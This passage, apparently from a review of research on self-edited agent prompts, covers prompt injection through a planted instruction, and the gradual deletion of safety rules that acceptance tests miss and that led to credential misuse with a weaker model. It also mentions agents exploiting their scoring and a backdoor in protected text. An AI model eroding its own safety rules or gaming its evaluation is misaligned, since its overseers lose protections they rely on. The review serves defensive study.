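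RoP learns its corrections from the same five kinds of damage it is tested on. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that these leave out much of what real users write, including slang, dialect and mixed languages. The paper's subtitle mentions attacks, but nobody chose the changes for how much harm they would do. RoP might not help with the tampered leaflet either, since a planted instruction can be spelled perfectly, and a stage meant to preserve the original meaning may preserve that instruction too.

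An instruction that works against one attack may not work against another. In *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write an instruction for undoing a known kind of misleading change to program code. The task was to label what the code did, and the researchers used only code that GPT-4 had labelled correctly before the change. The instruction cut GPT-4's error rate from 21.0% to 3.9%. Against the milder version of a different attack, it cut the error rate from 18.7% to 13.0%. Against the stronger version, the error rate was about the same without the instruction (21.9%) as with it (22.2%).

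Paraphrases differ from both typing errors and attacks, because they change the wording of the prompt but not its meaning. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, select prompts for accuracy and for stability under paraphrase. For a prompt P, their score is

J(P) = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

The flip rate is the share of answers that change when a paraphrase replaces P, averaged over three paraphrases. In each round, a model reads the wrong answers and the unstable ones, then proposes new prompts. The best candidate replaces the current prompt if it has a higher J.

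They tested three models on three tasks that involve reading medical records, such as identifying a patient's type of multiple sclerosis. Selecting by the combined score instead of accuracy alone lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine model-task pairs. On average, the flip rate fell by 7.4 points and accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

The largest improvement in flip rate came with a drop in accuracy. When Llama-4 Maverick had to decide whether a patient's chart could support a given request, its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. A prompt that made the model answer "yes" every time would have a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate means little unless accuracy stays high. Each experiment used only 50 examples and three random seeds, and none tested attacks. Stability under paraphrase is useful where hospitals reword each other's prompts, but a model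 with a stable prompt could still follow an instruction in a corrupted record.

### Safeguards for an editor

Locking safety text is a direct safeguard, and *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) shows why an acceptance test can't replace it. The agent in the study kept login details for several people. Its prompt had four overlapping rules against using the wrong person's details, and two of these each prevented nearly all misuse alone. If an edit deletes one of those two, the other still works, so the acceptance test detects almost no new harm.

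The researchers define the margin as the smallest number of deletions that makes the agent unsafe, meaning that it does harm in more than 5% of test cases. For a set of rules T with harm rate h, this is

m(T) = min { number of rules deleted from T : h(remaining rules) > 0.05 }

The starting prompt had a margin of 2. A deletion that leaves the agent safe can add harm in at most 5% of cases, so four test cases reveal it with a probability of at most

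1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

The measured increase was only 1.6%, which four cases would reveal about 6% of the time.

In 27 runs, the researchers proposed deleting one rule after another. An acceptance test that required only a higher score accepted 48% of the deletions, and five of the six runs that used it ended with an unsafe agent. Requiring a statistically significant improvement cut the acceptance rate to 4%, and no run with that test ended with an unsafe agent.

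The significance test worked because following these rules barely lowered the agent's score. In a second environment, the agent had to clear old data within a tight step limit. Following the rules used up steps, so deleting them really did improve the score. The stricter test failed to preserve protection in 7 of 12 runs with the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

More test cases can make this worse. When a rule lowered task success by about 15 points, all six agents stayed safe in runs that tested 20 tasks at a time, but none did in runs that tested 40. A larger sample is the usual way to guard against lucky scores, but it also makes it easier to detect that a safety rule lowers task success.

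The missing rules may matter only later, when the prompt is reused with a weaker model. One agent lost three safeguards, but its harm rate stayed at 2.5%. When So and colleagues reused its prompt with the weaker Qwen3-30B, the agent misused credentials in 57.5% of runs.

They report that two safeguards preserved the spare protection. One restored the safety text after every edit. The other removed each rule in turn and accepted an edit only if the agent stayed safe without that rule, which took 30 extra runs per rule. But keeping the rules' wording isn't enough, because GEPA kept every safety rule word for word and a weaker model still misused credentials under two of its three final prompts. Edits outside the rules may matter too.

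Most of these experiments used deliberately proposed deletions, so they don't show how often an ordinary editor would make such deletions. In 18 other runs, a model could rewrite the text freely to make the prompt cheaper to use. It rarely deleted a whole rule, but it loosened the checks inside the rules. When tested individually, the rewritten rules let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

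Other systems enforce locks in software. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. *Enmo Safety* (2026) lets a model edit a safety prompt, but limits each update to one of seven operations and rejects phrases that unconditionally weaken safety. That screen might miss an edit that only loosens a rule. Both are working designs, and they provide weaker evidence than a comparison of runs with and without a lock. People should also approve text before locking it, because in the trivia experiments by Koh and colleagues a backdoor ended up in a protected section.

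Records of where text came from are most useful after something has gone wrong. *Enmo Safety* logs each update with its reason, the examples behind it and its scores. In the shop, such a log could help staff trace a bad refund rule to the leaflet that prompted it. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a test in which supplying the source of each memory reduced the influence of old memories on an agent. The benefit depended on whether the memories actually conflicted and the corrections were reliable. A record can show that a claim came from a leaflet, but not that the leaflet is genuine. Restoring an earlier prompt also won't recover refunds already paid. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* therefore recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, for a limited time.

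Tests with an attacker provide some evidence that comparing edits with the original prompt helps, since Liao and colleagues' anchored merging worked well in most cases. Shim and colleagues' system also compares each edit with the original and returns the original if every proposed edit fails, but they tested it on accidental noise rather than attacks. Comparing the prompt's text would reveal the loss of a redundant safety rule, which comparing the agent's behaviour before and after an edit would miss.

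Human review of individual changes remains mostly a proposal. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) suggests that a model list all its changes and apply only those the user approves, perhaps with a judge model picking the most critical. *Infinity Machine* holds back any self-edit with a suspiciously large gain until someone reviews it. Its agents exploited the scoring four times, and this review could catch an edit that does so. It would probably miss the deletion of a redundant safety rule, because that deletion may bring hardly any gain.

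None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch harmful edits. Even a careful reviewer might approve removing a rule that seems to repeat another. To judge that edit, the reviewer would need to know whether the remaining rule works alone, including with any other model that may later use the prompt.
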